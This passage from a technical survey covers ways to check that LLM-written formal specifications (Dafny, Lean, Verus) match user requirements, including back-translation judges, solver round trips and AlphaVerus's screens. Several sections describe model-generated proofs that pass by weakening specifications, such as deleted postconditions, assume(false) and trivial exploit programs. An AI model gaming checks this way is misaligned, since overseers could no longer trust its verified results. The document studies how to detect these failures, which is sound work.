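Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues tested twelve models on 224 problems in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026). They compared pairs of programs that passed some basic tests but failed others. On average, 66% of the pairs failed together significantly more often than chance, and 72% did on edge cases. Voting among three programs from one model achieved 27% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, compared with 44% for programs from different models. Changing the prompt made little difference.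 The models were mostly small or a generation old, so the exact rates may not hold for current ones.

It isn't clear whether better models will share fewer mistakes. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' failures were less similar to those of other models. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which used multiple-choice questions, found that more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong. It also found more agreement between models from the same developer. Both results favour using a different developer's model for the reconstruction.

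The effect is clearest when one model both writes the specification and reconstructs it. Suppose that, for a given docstring, the model writes the right specification 60% of the time, makes one particular mistake 30% of the time, and makes errors that never recur the other 10%, so 40% of its specifications are wrong before any check. A single docstring-to-specification check accepts 60% of the right specifications and 30% of those with the common mistake, so a fifth of what it accepts is wrong. If the check is run ten times and only one match is required, the wrong share rises to about a third.

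In this example *u* is 0.3, which is not negligible. In the retry calculation above, the common mistake is as easy to reproduce as the correct answer.

### Mistakes that agreement can hide

The `MaxArray` method from earlier would be wrong for a user who wants 0 when the array is empty. Its docstring mentions a non-empty array, its specification requires one and its code relies on one, so the three agree and Clover should accept them. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their checks cannot detect an edge case missing from all three artifacts. If Dafny also verifies the calling code, it may expose the omission, because it must prove at every call that the array isn't empty. Otherwise someone has to test the empty array or ask the user.

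If the user mentioned empty arrays but a model dropped the detail when writing the docstring, Clover cannot catch the omission because it does not check the user's original request. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) describes a similar loop that translates a requirement into a formal statement, back into English, and then into a second formal statement. If the two formal statements differ, some step has changed the meaning. If they match, the first step could still be wrong, because an omission there carries over into the English and the second statement. Using the user's own words as the docstring lets the docstring-to-specification check compare the specification with the original request, so it can catch the missing case.

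A specification may also restate a bug in the code. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave three models 903 incorrect C programs and their requirements, without saying that the code was wrong. Each model wrote a faithful specification for only about a quarter of the programs. Of the specifications that parsed, 185 verified against the faulty code. Wang and colleagues classified 111 of these as "misled", meaning they described what the code did, and 74 as weak. The classification relied on test runs and agreed only moderately with human judgement, but misled specifications outnumbered weak ones for every model.

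A reconstruction that never sees the code is less likely to copy its bugs. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured this for tests rather than specifications. Tests that a model wrote after its own faulty code detected 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written without that code. Prompting for step-by-step reasoning didn't remove the effect. Clover's docstring-to-specification and docstring-to-code checks hide the original code, so they are the most likely to catch a copied bug, provided the docstring is right.

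Hiding the code still left three quarters of the faults undetected. Konstantinou and colleagues had chosen faults that few tests expose, so weak tests explain some of this, but shared misunderstandings probably contribute too. *Coding Triangle* (2025) found that models scored up to 40% higher on test cases they had written themselves than on the real ones. When the models wrote only the inputs and a correct program supplied the outputs, they scored at most 5% higher. Both figures are maxima, so they are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that a model's expected outputs often contain the same errors as its code.

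The three artifacts can also agree and still be wrong when the docstring is vague. For example, "Checks whether the array is sorted" leaves open whether repeated values are allowed. If the model always generates specifications that allow them, the specification and the code will agree with the docstring even when the user wanted strictly increasing values. If only some of its reconstructions allow them, the specifications won't all be equivalent, which is useful evidence that the docstring needs clarifying. Clover discards this evidence when it accepts the first match. A builder could instead keep all the reconstructions and show the user an input on which they differ.

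*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) examines such differences in CLEVER, the Lean benchmark on which Claude Code scored the 98.8% and 81.3% given earlier. For 13 of the 161 problems, the description allowed a valid reading other than the official one, and Claude never produced a specification equivalent to the official one. The readings most often differed over the boundary of the permitted inputs.

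Finally, names can reveal what an incomplete specification omits. Clover renames the method to `foo` but keeps the names of the parameters and results. For example, a method in MBPP-DFY-50 returns a value called `sorted`, which reveals most of the task. Renaming every identifier would help, but a model can still recognise a familiar task from a partial specification. The docstring-to-specification check is the better safeguard because it compares the conditions themselves.

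### Are shared omissions rare?

Sun and colleagues expect that the three artifacts will rarely agree and still be wrong, because language models learn from human writing and so should usually read a docstring as people do. They report no such case in their experiments, but CloverBench could hardly have produced one, since they left out variants with changes to all three artifacts. Better evidence comes from the trial in which GPT-4 wrote both the specification and the code, and Clover accepted none of the wrong attempts. Even in that trial, though, the docstrings were precise and written by people.

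Omissions are common in model-written specifications. *Re:Form* (2025) examined 115 failures of a model trained to write Dafny specifications and attributed 60 of them to weak specifications. The code in those cases often verified. Whether Clover would miss such a specification depends on whether a reconstruction omits the same thing.

The CLEVER audit measures this indirectly. Sosso and colleagues found faults in 80 of the benchmark's 161 human-written specifications and in a helper definition used by one more, and the benchmark's authors accepted every finding. Claude proved a program correct against 34 of these 81 flawed entries. Comparing specifications was much more effective at revealing faults. Across several runs, three models wrote a specification provably equivalent to the flawed original for only five of the 81. At least two of those five don't repeat an error in the original.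 One proof is vacuous because no program can satisfy either specification, and another depends on the faulty helper.

That supports the view that shared errors are rare, but the conditions made them less likely. People wrote the originals and models wrote the reconstructions, and 48 of the 80 faulty specifications contained slips in Lean notation, such as "and" where "implies" was needed, which a second writer has little reason to repeat.

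Misreadings are more likely to recur. Claude wrote specifications in two runs with different prompts. On ten problems, both specifications differed from the official reading, and on each problem they differed in the same direction (for example, both were stronger). Those readings could easily have passed a check in which Claude reconstructed its own specification.

Shared misreadings also occur outside benchmarks. Dubray (2026), in *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?*, audited the payment software of a working restaurant system against an emulator. The code and the emulator contained the same misreading, so the audit could not detect it.

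No published experiment seems to have measured the rate when one model writes the docstring, the specification and the code and then reconstructs each of them, which is the case that matters most for automated use. The evidence from repeated errors suggests the rate would be higher than in the CLEVER audit, especially for edge cases the user never mentioned.

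## Comparing a specification with its requirement by back-translation

A docstring, a specification and a program can agree with each other and still not match what the user wanted, so a check should use the user's own words when they are available. No solver can compare an English requirement with a formal specification, so a language model has to either read both or translate one of them first. *Back-translation* means translating the specification into plain English so that a model or a person can compare it with the requirement.

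### What each model call sees

The simplest check is a *direct judge*, a single model call that receives the requirement and the specification and answers whether they agree. However, a model that has seen the requirement may read into the specification what it expects to find. After reading "sort this list", it may mistake a specification that only requires the output to be in increasing order for a description of sorting, and overlook that an empty list satisfies it.

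*claimcheck*, by Amster, Baker and colleagues, presents a tool of the same name that uses two models to check a specification against its requirement. One model, the *informalizer*, describes the specification in English without seeing the requirement. The other, the judge, compares that description with the requirement without seeing the specification. Clover's specification-to-docstring check works in much the same way, but Sun and colleagues never compared it with a judge that reads both texts directly.

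In the loop from *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, described earlier, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett use a solver to test whether the first formal statement is equivalent to the one rebuilt from its English translation.

*Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026) presents Monty, which writes formal assertions for Java methods. Monty also back-translates, but its judge checks whether each clause of the requirement appears in the resulting description, and vice versa, and gives a score instead of a yes or no.

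| Design | What each call sees | What decides | Calls per specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct judge | Judge: requirement and specification | Yes or no | 1 |
| claimcheck | Informalizer: specification. Judge: requirement and description | Yes or no | 2 |
| Round trip with a solver | Translator: specification. Re-formalizer: description | Equivalence test | 2, plus any repairs |
| Monty | Translator: specification and Java code. Judge: requirement, description and the method's documentation | Average of eight scores | 9 |

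### A wrong index, step by step

One of the examples in *claimcheck* is a Dafny method that should remove the first element of an array `a` and return the rest as a new array `c`. Its specification, with the conditions rearranged slightly, is:

```dafny
method remove_front(a: array<int>) returns (c: array<int>)
  requires 1 <= a.Length
  ensures c[..] == a[0..a.Length - 1]
```

In Dafny, the slice `a[i..j]` starts at position i and stops just before position j. For the input [7, 8, 9], the output should be [8, 9], but the specification requires [7, 8]. A program that drops the last element satisfies the specification, so Dafny verifies it. The correct clause is `c[..] == a[1..]`.

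The informalizer reads only the specification and writes that `c` contains the elements of `a` from index 0 to `a.Length - 1`, adding in brackets that this means all elements except the last. The judge then compares this description with the requirement. It rejects the specification because the requirement is to remove the first element, but the description leaves out the last.

The example also shows how much the wording of the description matters. An array of length n has its last element at index n − 1, so without the remark in brackets, a reader could take "from index 0 to `a.Length - 1`" to mean the whole array. The method's name also reveals the requirement to the informalizer. The informalizer still described the slice correctly, but a builder could rename the method to `foo` to avoid this, as Clover does.

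### A benchmark with harmless edits

Researchers usually build test sets for such checks by taking faithful specifications and introducing errors into some of them. A judge could then get a perfect score by detecting which specifications had been edited, without understanding any of them. Amster and colleagues therefore added *controls*, specifications rewritten without changing their meaning, which the judge should accept.

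The benchmark has 3,234 rows, each pairing a requirement with a specification or theorem statement. 362 are Dafny specifications from CloverBench, and the other 2,872 are university competition problems from PutnamBench, stated in the proof languages Lean, Isabelle and Rocq. The program that swaps two integers illustrates the kinds of Dafny row. Its inputs are X and Y, and its outputs are x and y.

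| Kind of row | Number | Example | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62 | "Swap two integers", with `x == Y` and `y == X` | accept |
| Control | 118 | The two conditions joined into one with `&&` | accept |
| Requirement changed | 62 | "Assign the second integer to the first integer", same specification | reject |
| Specification changed | 60 | Precondition permits only X = 0 | reject |
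| Specification and code changed | 60 | Both integers come back unchanged | reject |

All 182 rows with a mismatch still verify. The verifier had to prove that the rewritten specification in each Dafny control was equivalent to the original. On these rows, a judge that rejects every edited specification would accept only 62 of the 180 faithful ones.

Amster and colleagues score each check by *macro recall*, the average of two rates:

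$$\text{macro recall} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{faithful rows accepted}}{\text{all faithful rows}} + \frac{\text{unfaithful rows rejected}}{\text{all unfaithful rows}}\right).$$

Equivalently, it is 100% minus the average of the false-rejection and false-acceptance rates. A judge that accepts everything scores 50%, and the edit-spotting judge would score 67% on the Dafny rows.

### What the separate description adds

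The main experiment used two Anthropic models, Claude Haiku 4.5 as the informalizer and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. Sonnet also served as the direct judge, in two versions. One received only the requirement and the specification. The other, the *informed* direct judge, also received the lists of harmless rewrites and kinds of mismatch from claimcheck's prompt. Without this second version, a better score for claimcheck might only have reflected a better prompt.

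| Check on the Dafny rows | Faithful accepted | Unfaithful rejected | Macro recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct judge | about 80% | about 88% | 84.0% |
| Informed direct judge | 85.6% | 92.3% | 88.9% |
| claimcheck | 91.7% | 94.5% | 93.1% |

The plain direct judge erred especially often on rows in which the requirement had changed but the specification still described the original task, missing a quarter of them.

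Claimcheck rejected 15 faithful specifications and accepted 10 unfaithful ones, compared with 26 and 14 for the informed direct judge. Most of the improvement came from fewer false rejections. The ten false acceptances are also a large improvement on Clover's version of this check with GPT-4, which in one run missed 36 of 60 weakened specifications.

In the other three languages, claimcheck's macro recall was 4.7 to 6.0 points higher than the informed direct judge's, but claimcheck also accepted more of the unfaithful statements. The increase was at most 3.3 points in Isabelle and Rocq. In Lean, false acceptances rose from 4.1% to 11.6%, while acceptance of faithful statements rose from about 70% to 87%. Despite the clear gain in macro recall, claimcheck is therefore the worse choice in Lean for someone whose main worry is accepting an unfaithful specification.

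Amster and colleagues then changed one part of the tool at a time.

In the variant without back-translation, the judge kept its prompt and answer format but read the specification itself. This variant scored 86.7% on Dafny, 5.0 points below the version in which the judge sees both the specification and its description. It also scored below the informed direct judge in all four languages, so the wording of the judge's task doesn't explain claimcheck's advantage.

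Showing the informalizer the requirement lowered the Dafny score from 93.1% to 90.1%. Across the four languages, the share of unfaithful rows that the check rejected fell by 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points, while the share of faithful rows it accepted held steady or rose. We would expect this pattern if the informalizer repeats the requirement instead of describing the specification, and it is the best evidence for hiding the requirement from the informalizer.

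**Judge shown the specification.** Giving the judge the specification as well as the description lowered the Dafny score to 91.7%. The judge became stricter, and its acceptance rate for faithful rows fell by 2.8 points on Dafny and by 9.9 to 12.0 points in the other three languages. Macro recall fell by much less than the acceptance rate, so in those three languages the judge must also have rejected more of the unfaithful statements (about four to six points more in Lean). A builder who wants to avoid false acceptances might prefer this version, even though its overall score is lower.

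Removing some of the harmless rewrites from the prompt changed macro recall by at most 0.8 points, so performance on the controls did not depend simply on having the answers listed in the prompt.

### Stronger judges gain less

The gain from back-translation depended heavily on the judge. The next table gives macro recall on the Dafny rows for four judges, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the informalizer throughout. In the last column, the judge also sees the specification. This is the only version that Amster and colleagues ran with every judge.

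| Judge | Direct | Informed direct | With back-translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 69.0% | 84.0% | 87.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 75.1% | 80.3% | 81.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.0% | 88.9% | 91.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 91.4% | 95.6% | 95.3% |

For Gemini, the strongest of the four, back-translation and informed direct judging differed by less than a point in every language. At the other extreme, DeepSeek with its reasoning mode off scored 54.7% on Lean when it judged directly, barely better than guessing, and 82.2% when it had a description to read.

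A single informed call to Gemini also did better on Dafny than the best version of claimcheck with Sonnet, so changing the judge can help more than adding a step. Gemini might still benefit from the fully blind version of claimcheck, which did better with Sonnet in all four languages than the version tested with Gemini.

These rates may not hold outside the benchmark. People or fixed rules introduced all of its errors, so it doesn't measure how well the checks find mistakes that models make when they write specifications. In Isabelle and Rocq, most of the unfaithful statements are negations of the original, which are the easiest errors to notice. The specifications are also short enough for a model to process at once.

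Test sets like this can also leak their answers. In an earlier version of the experiment, each row's identifier recorded how the row had been made, and it appeared in claimcheck's prompts but not in the direct judge's. Amster and colleagues removed the identifier and replaced the results.

### Why Mathesis found the opposite

In an earlier comparison, however, direct judging did better than back-translation. *Mathesis* (Yu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) tested both on Lean translations of proof problems from China's college entrance exam. The direct judge had an F1 score of 0.85, compared with 0.65 for back-translation.

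F1 combines precision, the share of accepted statements that are faithful, with recall, the share of faithful statements that the check accepts:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

The direct judge had 73% precision and 100% recall, while back-translation had 93% precision and 50% recall. So the direct judge accepted too many unfaithful statements, and back-translation rejected too many faithful ones. F1 doesn't weight these errors equally because it leaves out the number of unfaithful statements a check correctly rejects.

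A later version of the paper, which Yu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) presented at the ICLR conference, gives enough detail to estimate the counts. About 55 of the 98 statements must have been faithful. The table includes LeanScorer, a third check that Yu and colleagues designed, and a hypothetical check that accepts everything.

| Check | Faithful accepted (of about 55) | Unfaithful accepted (of about 43) | F1 | Macro recall |
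|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct judge | all | about 20 | 0.85 | about 76% |
| Back-translation | about half | about 2 | 0.65 | about 73% |
| LeanScorer | about 49 | about 3 | 0.92 | about 91% |
| Accept everything | all | all | 0.72 | 50% |

Accepting every statement would have given a higher F1 score than back-translation did. Measured by macro recall, the gap between the direct judge and back-translation shrinks to a few points, and back-translation accepted about a tenth as many unfaithful statements as the direct judge. Back-translation could therefore be the better filter.

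The acceptance rule is one likely reason that back-translation rejected half of the faithful statements. Both checks ran four times and accepted a statement only if all four outputs agreed. If the runs were independent, a check that accepts a faithful statement 84% of the time would accept it four times in a row only half the time. Clover requires only one success in several runs, which makes acceptance more likely.

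The experiments also used different models. Yu and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3 in every role, including the back-translation. In the later experiment, the weaker judges gained most from a description, so a weak judge alone wouldn't explain Yu and colleagues' result. But those judges read descriptions by Claude Haiku 4.5, and nobody seems to have tested how much a poor informalizer reduces judges' accuracy. Its mistakes would cause false rejections, since a description that drops a condition no longer matches the requirement.

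The two tests also got their errors and labels from different sources. In the *Mathesis* test, a model called Herald wrote the 98 statements and three experts labelled them, who agreed at once on 80 and settled the rest by discussion. In the claimcheck benchmark, most labels follow from how someone edited the row. Model-written statements vary more in wording and structure, so a judge has more harmless differences to mistake for real ones. claimcheck's list of harmless rewrites addresses this problem. The first version of Monty, built by Liu and colleagues, had the same problem: it checked whether two English texts were equivalent and was too sensitive to phrasing.

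The two experiments differ too much for either to refute the other. The *Mathesis* test has more realistic errors, while the claimcheck benchmark is much larger and has a fairer baseline. An experiment with model-written Dafny specifications, expert labels and an informed direct judge would be more conclusive than either.

### Splitting the requirement into parts

LeanScorer, which doesn't use back-translation, did best in the *Mathesis* test. One language-model call lists the conditions and conclusions in the requirement. A second call takes the requirement, this list and the formal statement, and labels each part as a match, a minor inconsistency or a major one. It also checks for missing or added conditions. A formula then combines the labels into a score, and a statement passes at 0.6 or above. *FormalRx* (2026), which studies errors in formal translations of mathematics, reproduced the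 method with comparable results.

Yu and colleagues intend a single major inconsistency to reject the statement. The printed formula doesn't ensure this, because it takes the best score over subsets of the labels. With one major inconsistency and three matches, it gives a score of 0.75. Anyone reusing the method should test for major inconsistencies before computing the score.

Comparing a specification with its requirement part by part can also fail to catch a trivial statement. Some model-written theorems had the conclusion `True`, which needs no proof, and listed the intended conclusion among the assumptions. Every part of the requirement appeared somewhere in these theorems, and LeanScorer sometimes accepted them. Yu and colleagues removed them with a separate filter.

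LeanScorer's precision was 94% on Herald's statements, but it was lower on statements from the model that Yu and colleagues trained with a direct judge as part of its reward. Among statements for 50 exam problems that LeanScorer had passed, experts found 35 correct before the last stage of training and 39 after it. On easier problems from another benchmark, they found 45 and 46 correct out of 50. The problems and grading instructions differed from those in the Herald test, so we can't attribute the whole drop to training.

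### A solver in place of the judge

A solver gives a more definite answer than a judge about whether two formal statements are equivalent. Amrollahi and colleagues use the solver Z3 to search for a situation in which one statement is true and the other false. If none exists, the statements are equivalent. Otherwise, Z3 can return one as a counterexample.

But this check can miss an error in the first formal statement, as it would with the faulty `remove_front` specification. An accurate translator would write "returns all elements except the last", and an accurate re-formalizer would turn that into `c[..] == a[..a.Length - 1]`. The result is equivalent to the original specification, so the check would pass, although neither matches the requirement.

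Formalizing the *requirement* a second time would catch the error, because a good model would produce `c[..] == a[1..]`. Clover's docstring-to-specification check does this with one call instead of two.

Amrollahi and colleagues tried the round trip on 150 traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules from Texas law, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. They fixed a vocabulary of predicates for each area of law in advance so that both translations would use the same terms. On the first pass, the two formal statements were equivalent for 45% to 67% of the rules, depending on the model and the area.

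When the statements differed, a model examined the rule, both formal statements, and the English description, and identified the earliest step that had changed the meaning. Another model call repaired that step, and the system redid the steps after it. With up to three rounds of repair, 79% to 86% of the rules passed. Each repair took an average of 7 to 26 model calls.

The diagnosis was the weak point. When prompted to examine the steps in order and stop at the first fault, GPT-5.2 attributed the fault to the first translation in 83% of cases on the traffic rules and 97% on the wildlife rules. Without that instruction, the figures were 9% and 16%. When Claude did the diagnosis for GPT's translations, 91% of the traffic rules and 95% of the wildlife rules passed.

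Repairing the description or the second formal statement leaves the original specification unchanged, so a higher pass rate doesn't mean that the formal statements improved by the same amount. Such a repair may remove a false alarm, but it may also let a faulty specification pass.

There is modest evidence that passing the solver's test indicates a faithful rule. Amrollahi and colleagues used a small language-inference model to compare each rule with its English description. The model flagged an unrelated or contradictory meaning about twice as often for rules that failed the test after repair as for rules that passed. It still flagged about 16% of the passing rules, though it is unreliable on legal text.

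One of the researchers also judged 25 formal statements without knowing the solver's verdict. Of these, 13 of the 14 that had passed and 8 of the 11 that had failed were faithful. The other four had minor faults. A difference at least this large in the same direction would arise by chance about one time in five. The eight faithful statements that failed suggest that many failures come from the later translations.

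*Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (Hall and Eiers, 2026) applied the same round trip to medical devices. All 64 requirements for a dialysis machine passed on the first attempt, as did 135 of 144 for a pain-relief pump. These requirements probably did so much better than the Texas statutes because most have a regular form, such as "if the volume exceeds 400 mL, the alarm shall activate". The result shows that the translations were stable, but not how many wrong formal statements the round trip would catch.

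Hall and Eiers also used the solver to test the requirements themselves. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 formalize each requirement five times and checked whether the results were equivalent. For a permitted temperature range of 33 to 40°C, some versions included the endpoints and others didn't, and the solver returned 33°C as a case where they differed. For 12 of the 64 dialysis requirements, the five versions were not all equivalent. A round trip could easily miss this ambiguity, because the first formal statement contains only one reading and the English description then states that reading explicitly.

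### Matching clauses in both directions

Monty uses back-translation to choose among several candidate assertions. For example, one requirement is that after inserting an element at a valid index of a Java list, the value at that index is the inserted element. Inserting at the end is allowed, so the valid indices include the list's old size, but one candidate covered only smaller indices. Monty's judge detected the missing case when it compared the clauses and gave an average score of 0.525 on a scale from −1 to 1, below the cut-off of 0.6.

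Another candidate received a perfect score even though evaluating it could crash when the inserted element was null, a fault that random tests exposed. Monty both scores each candidate and runs it on random tests. If two candidates score well but only one passes the tests, Monty asks the user to decide a concrete case on which they differ.

Liu and colleagues compared five ways of scoring candidates, using the open-weight model GPT-oss-120B. They measured each by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct candidate scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Ties count as half, and guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

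| Scoring method | Sees the method's context | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Direct judge | yes | 0.622 |
| Back-translation, one overall question | no | 0.610 |
| Back-translation, entailment in both directions | no | 0.608 |
| Back-translation, clause by clause | no | 0.618 |
| Back-translation, clause by clause | yes | 0.659 |

Clause matching performed best, but none of the approaches was good at distinguishing correct specifications from incorrect ones. Without the context, clause matching did no better than the direct judge, so much of its advantage may come from knowing what the method does. On human-written requirements, the entailment approach outperformed clause matching, 0.737 to 0.664.

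Monty's instructions are also not well suited to catching weak specifications, because they tell the judge to ignore fine details and allow small additions such as explicit bounds. This helps when people leave obvious conditions unstated. But if a precondition adds a bound that excludes valid inputs, a program can meet the specification without handling those inputs, and the judge may accept the added bound.

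The whole pipeline did better than its scores alone would suggest, partly because of the random tests. With Qwen2.5-Coder, a smaller model, 75% of first attempts on the main dataset were right, compared with 91.6% of the assertions Monty returned. There was less room for improvement with stronger models. On a set of 96 tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 got 87 right at the first attempt. With Monty, it returned 95 answers, of which 88 were right.

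### When each design is worth its cost

With a strong judge, an informed direct call is the best starting point. It requires only one call, and on the available evidence back-translation adds almost nothing to it. The list of harmless rewrites matters more than the number of steps, since it raised every judge's Dafny score by at least four points. A builder should still test the judge on local examples, including some harmless rewrites.

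Blind back-translation is worth the extra call when the judge is weaker or false rejections are a serious problem. The informalizer can be a small model. The description also helps users who can't read Dafny, because they can still see that "all elements except the last" is wrong.

Running both checks is better still if a person is available to settle disagreements. On the 362 Dafny rows, claimcheck and the informed direct judge gave different verdicts on 33, and both were wrong on another 16. A person who decided those 33 correctly would cut the errors from claimcheck's 25 to 16 and would have to read roughly one specification in eleven. Without a person, accepting only what both checks accept can't increase false acceptances, though it will reject more specifications that are faithful.

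The solver-based round trip suits formal languages with fast, reliable equivalence tests, and it requires someone to prepare a shared vocabulary. Even for those languages, it is usually better to use the calls to formalize the requirement several times independently, because this can expose a wrong specification as well as an ambiguous requirement. Monty's method, which uses nine calls per candidate, is worthwhile mainly when the system already has several candidates and can run the code. For long requirements without runnable code, LeanScorer's method of splitting the requirement into parts takes only two calls, but it needs a separate test for trivial specifications.

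## Screening specifications inside a self-improving pipeline

*AlphaVerus* (Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck, 2024) describes a self-improving pipeline with three screens meant to keep weak specifications out of the examples used to guide later rounds.

AlphaVerus is a pipeline for getting a language model to write verified Rust code in Verus. Almost no examples of such code existed at the time, and fewer than ten public repositories used Verus. Dafny is older and has many more programs, so AlphaVerus translates Dafny programs into Verus and uses the successful translations as examples for translating harder programs.

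### One round of AlphaVerus

The source programs come from DafnyBench, a collection from which Aggarwal and colleagues kept the 562 programs that need proof annotations to verify. The translator is Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. Its weights never change. Each round changes only the examples in its prompts, which come from a pool that starts with five programs from the Verus repository. In outline, a round works like this:

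```
for each Dafny program:
    sample 256 Verus translations, with examples from the pool in the prompt
    if none verifies: repair the ones that parse, using tree search
    for each translation that verifies:
        if any of the three screens rejects it: discard it
        otherwise: add it to the pool for the next round
```

The tree search starts from a translation that parses but doesn't verify. The model reads the program with Verus's error messages and writes several repaired versions, then repairs those in turn, up to eight levels deep. To decide which versions deserve more attempts, AlphaVerus scores each one:

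$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{verified functions} - 0.1 \times \text{errors} - 0.03 \times \text{warnings}}{\text{all functions}}$$

A program with two of its three functions verified and one error scores (2 − 0.1)/3, or 0.63. Successful repairs also become examples, so each round gives the model more cases of errors and their fixes.

Repair can weaken the specification, because deleting a postcondition is often the easiest way to make a failed proof succeed. AlphaVerus's repair prompt forbids any change to the preconditions and postconditions, except that the model may add a precondition that keeps the inputs small enough to avoid overflow. This exception is there because integers in Rust have a size limit and those in Dafny don't. AlphaVerus relies on the model to follow this instruction and on the screens to catch violations. *AuXSpec* (2026) describes a later, stricter pipeline for the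 proof language Lean. Once that pipeline has accepted a specification, each repair round can modify only the faulty block of code.

By the end, AlphaVerus had translated 247 programs, about 45% of the source collection. With examples from the pool in its prompts and tree search for repairs, Llama solved 32.9% of 85 programming tasks that had human-written specifications, up from 11.8%. The examples also raised GPT-4o's success rate from 27.1% to 37.7%. Faults in the pool could also carry over to other models that use its examples.

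### String rules

The simplest screen looks for forbidden text. Verus has an `assume` statement, which developers use while debugging a proof to make the verifier accept a condition without proof. Anything follows from a false assumption, so a function that begins with `assume(false)` verifies against any postcondition. The attribute `#[verifier::external]` makes Verus ignore a function's body. AlphaVerus rejects translations that contain either construct or certain trivial preconditions. There are few such constructs, so a short list written by hand is enough.

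Rules of this kind can also check for missing postconditions. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced another group's Dafny pipeline with Claude Opus 4.7. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs the pipeline wrote for HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition. In their own pipeline, Vempaty and colleagues required at least one postcondition to mention a predicate or function from the separate specification file. This check takes less than ten milliseconds, and about 27% of the components that Dafny had verified failed it.

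That 27% may include good specifications, since a good postcondition written out in full would also fail the rule. The rule can also pass a bad postcondition. Suppose the specification file defines `MaxCorrect` for the largest-element task as `result >= 0`. A postcondition that mentions `MaxCorrect` would then pass, and a program that returns 0 for [5, 3, 7] would verify.

### Comparing the translation with its source

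The comparison model, which is Llama again with a different prompt, receives the Dafny program and its Verus translation and checks whether their preconditions and postconditions are the same. It is prompted to ignore rewording and reasonable limits on input size. For a Fibonacci function, for example, a limit of 47 is acceptable but a limit of 5 is not.

AlphaVerus samples 32 verdicts on each translation and discards it if at least *r* are rejections. Aggarwal and colleagues don't give the value of *r*, which strongly affects how many faithful and faulty translations pass. Suppose the verdicts are independent, and each has a 10% chance of rejecting a faithful translation and a 40% chance of rejecting a faulty one. With *r* = 1, the screen would discard 97% of faithful translations. With *r* = 16, it would discard almost none of them, but it would also pass five out of six faulty ones.

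One of the published example translations has a fault that this screen should have caught. The Dafny program defines a sequence R that starts at 0. Step n subtracts n from the previous value if that value is greater than n, and adds n otherwise. The Verus translation replaces this definition with the postcondition `r == n * (n + 1) / 2`. Both give 0, 1, 3 and 6 for n from 0 to 3, but at n = 4 the sequence drops to 2 while the formula gives 10. The translated program runs a loop that only counts to n, then computes the formula. Verus accepts the program because its code satisfies the postcondition.

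Running both programs on the first five inputs would have exposed the error, and a pipeline that starts from working code can always run this check. *ATLAS* (2025), a later pipeline for verified Dafny programs, uses test cases to filter out degenerate specifications.

The comparison model also can't make a translation better than its source. If the Dafny specification is weak, an accurate translation will be equally weak and should pass.

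### The exploit check

The third screen uses only the specification, not the source. AlphaVerus asks the model for a trivial program that satisfies the specification and runs Verus on the result. If Verus accepts any of 32 attempts, AlphaVerus discards the translation. According to the prompt, a trivial solution is usually one to five lines long, uses no complex data structures, and often returns a constant. One of the prompt's examples is a function that should compute a power of two but has the postcondition `result == result`, which is true of any output.

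AlphaVerus adds each successful exploit to a separate pool and draws examples from that pool for later exploit prompts. The pool held 579 exploits by the end, so the check should have become better at finding familiar weaknesses over the rounds.

When this check finds an exploit, the verifier has proved that the trivial program meets the specification, so the result does not depend on a language model's judgement in the way a comparison of two texts does. We learn much less when it finds nothing. If each attempt has a 10% chance of finding an exploit, 32 independent attempts will find one 97% of the time, but with a 1% chance per attempt they will find one only 27.5% of the time. Extra attempts make this check stricter, unlike extra runs of Clover's checks, which make those checks more lenient.

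The exploit check can reject a faithful specification when the task has a short, correct solution. Swapping two integers takes only one line, for example, so an attempt at a trivial program may be correct. Aggarwal and colleagues probably removed most such tasks by excluding programs that need no proof annotations. *SWE-Proof* (2026), which applies machine-checked proofs to real software issues, describes a more general solution. It runs the task's tests on every attack program that verifies, and counts the specification as weak only if the program fails them. In one set of twenty attack programs, two verified but were wrong, while another verified and passed the hidden tests, so it was a correct program written differently.

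### Trying it on the sorting specifications

The sorting specifications from earlier show which weaknesses the exploit check is likely to find. The last column lists the results we expect based on the prompt, not measured results.

| Clauses | A wrong program that satisfies them | Exploit check |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Return an empty list | Rejects |
| Order and length | Return a list of zeros as long as the input | Rejects |
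| Order, length and set of values | Sort, then change how often some values occur | Probably passes |
| Order and multiset | None | Passes |

The prompt asks for programs like the first two, but not for anything like the third, which needs a correct sorting program with a few extra lines at the end:

```dafny
// r is already a correctly sorted copy of s
if |r| >= 3 && r[0] < r[1] && r[1] == r[2] {
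  r := r[1 := r[0]];   // [1, 3, 3] becomes [1, 1, 3]
}
```

The result still satisfies all three clauses, though Dafny might need a hint to prove the last one. A pipeline already has a verified program for each specification, so it could make small changes like this one and test whether the altered program still verifies. *P³* (2026), which introduces a Lean benchmark based on open-source software, similarly checks that each specification rejects altered versions of the original program that behave differently. A language model then flags specifications that are trivial or irrelevant.

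### How often an exploit search succeeds

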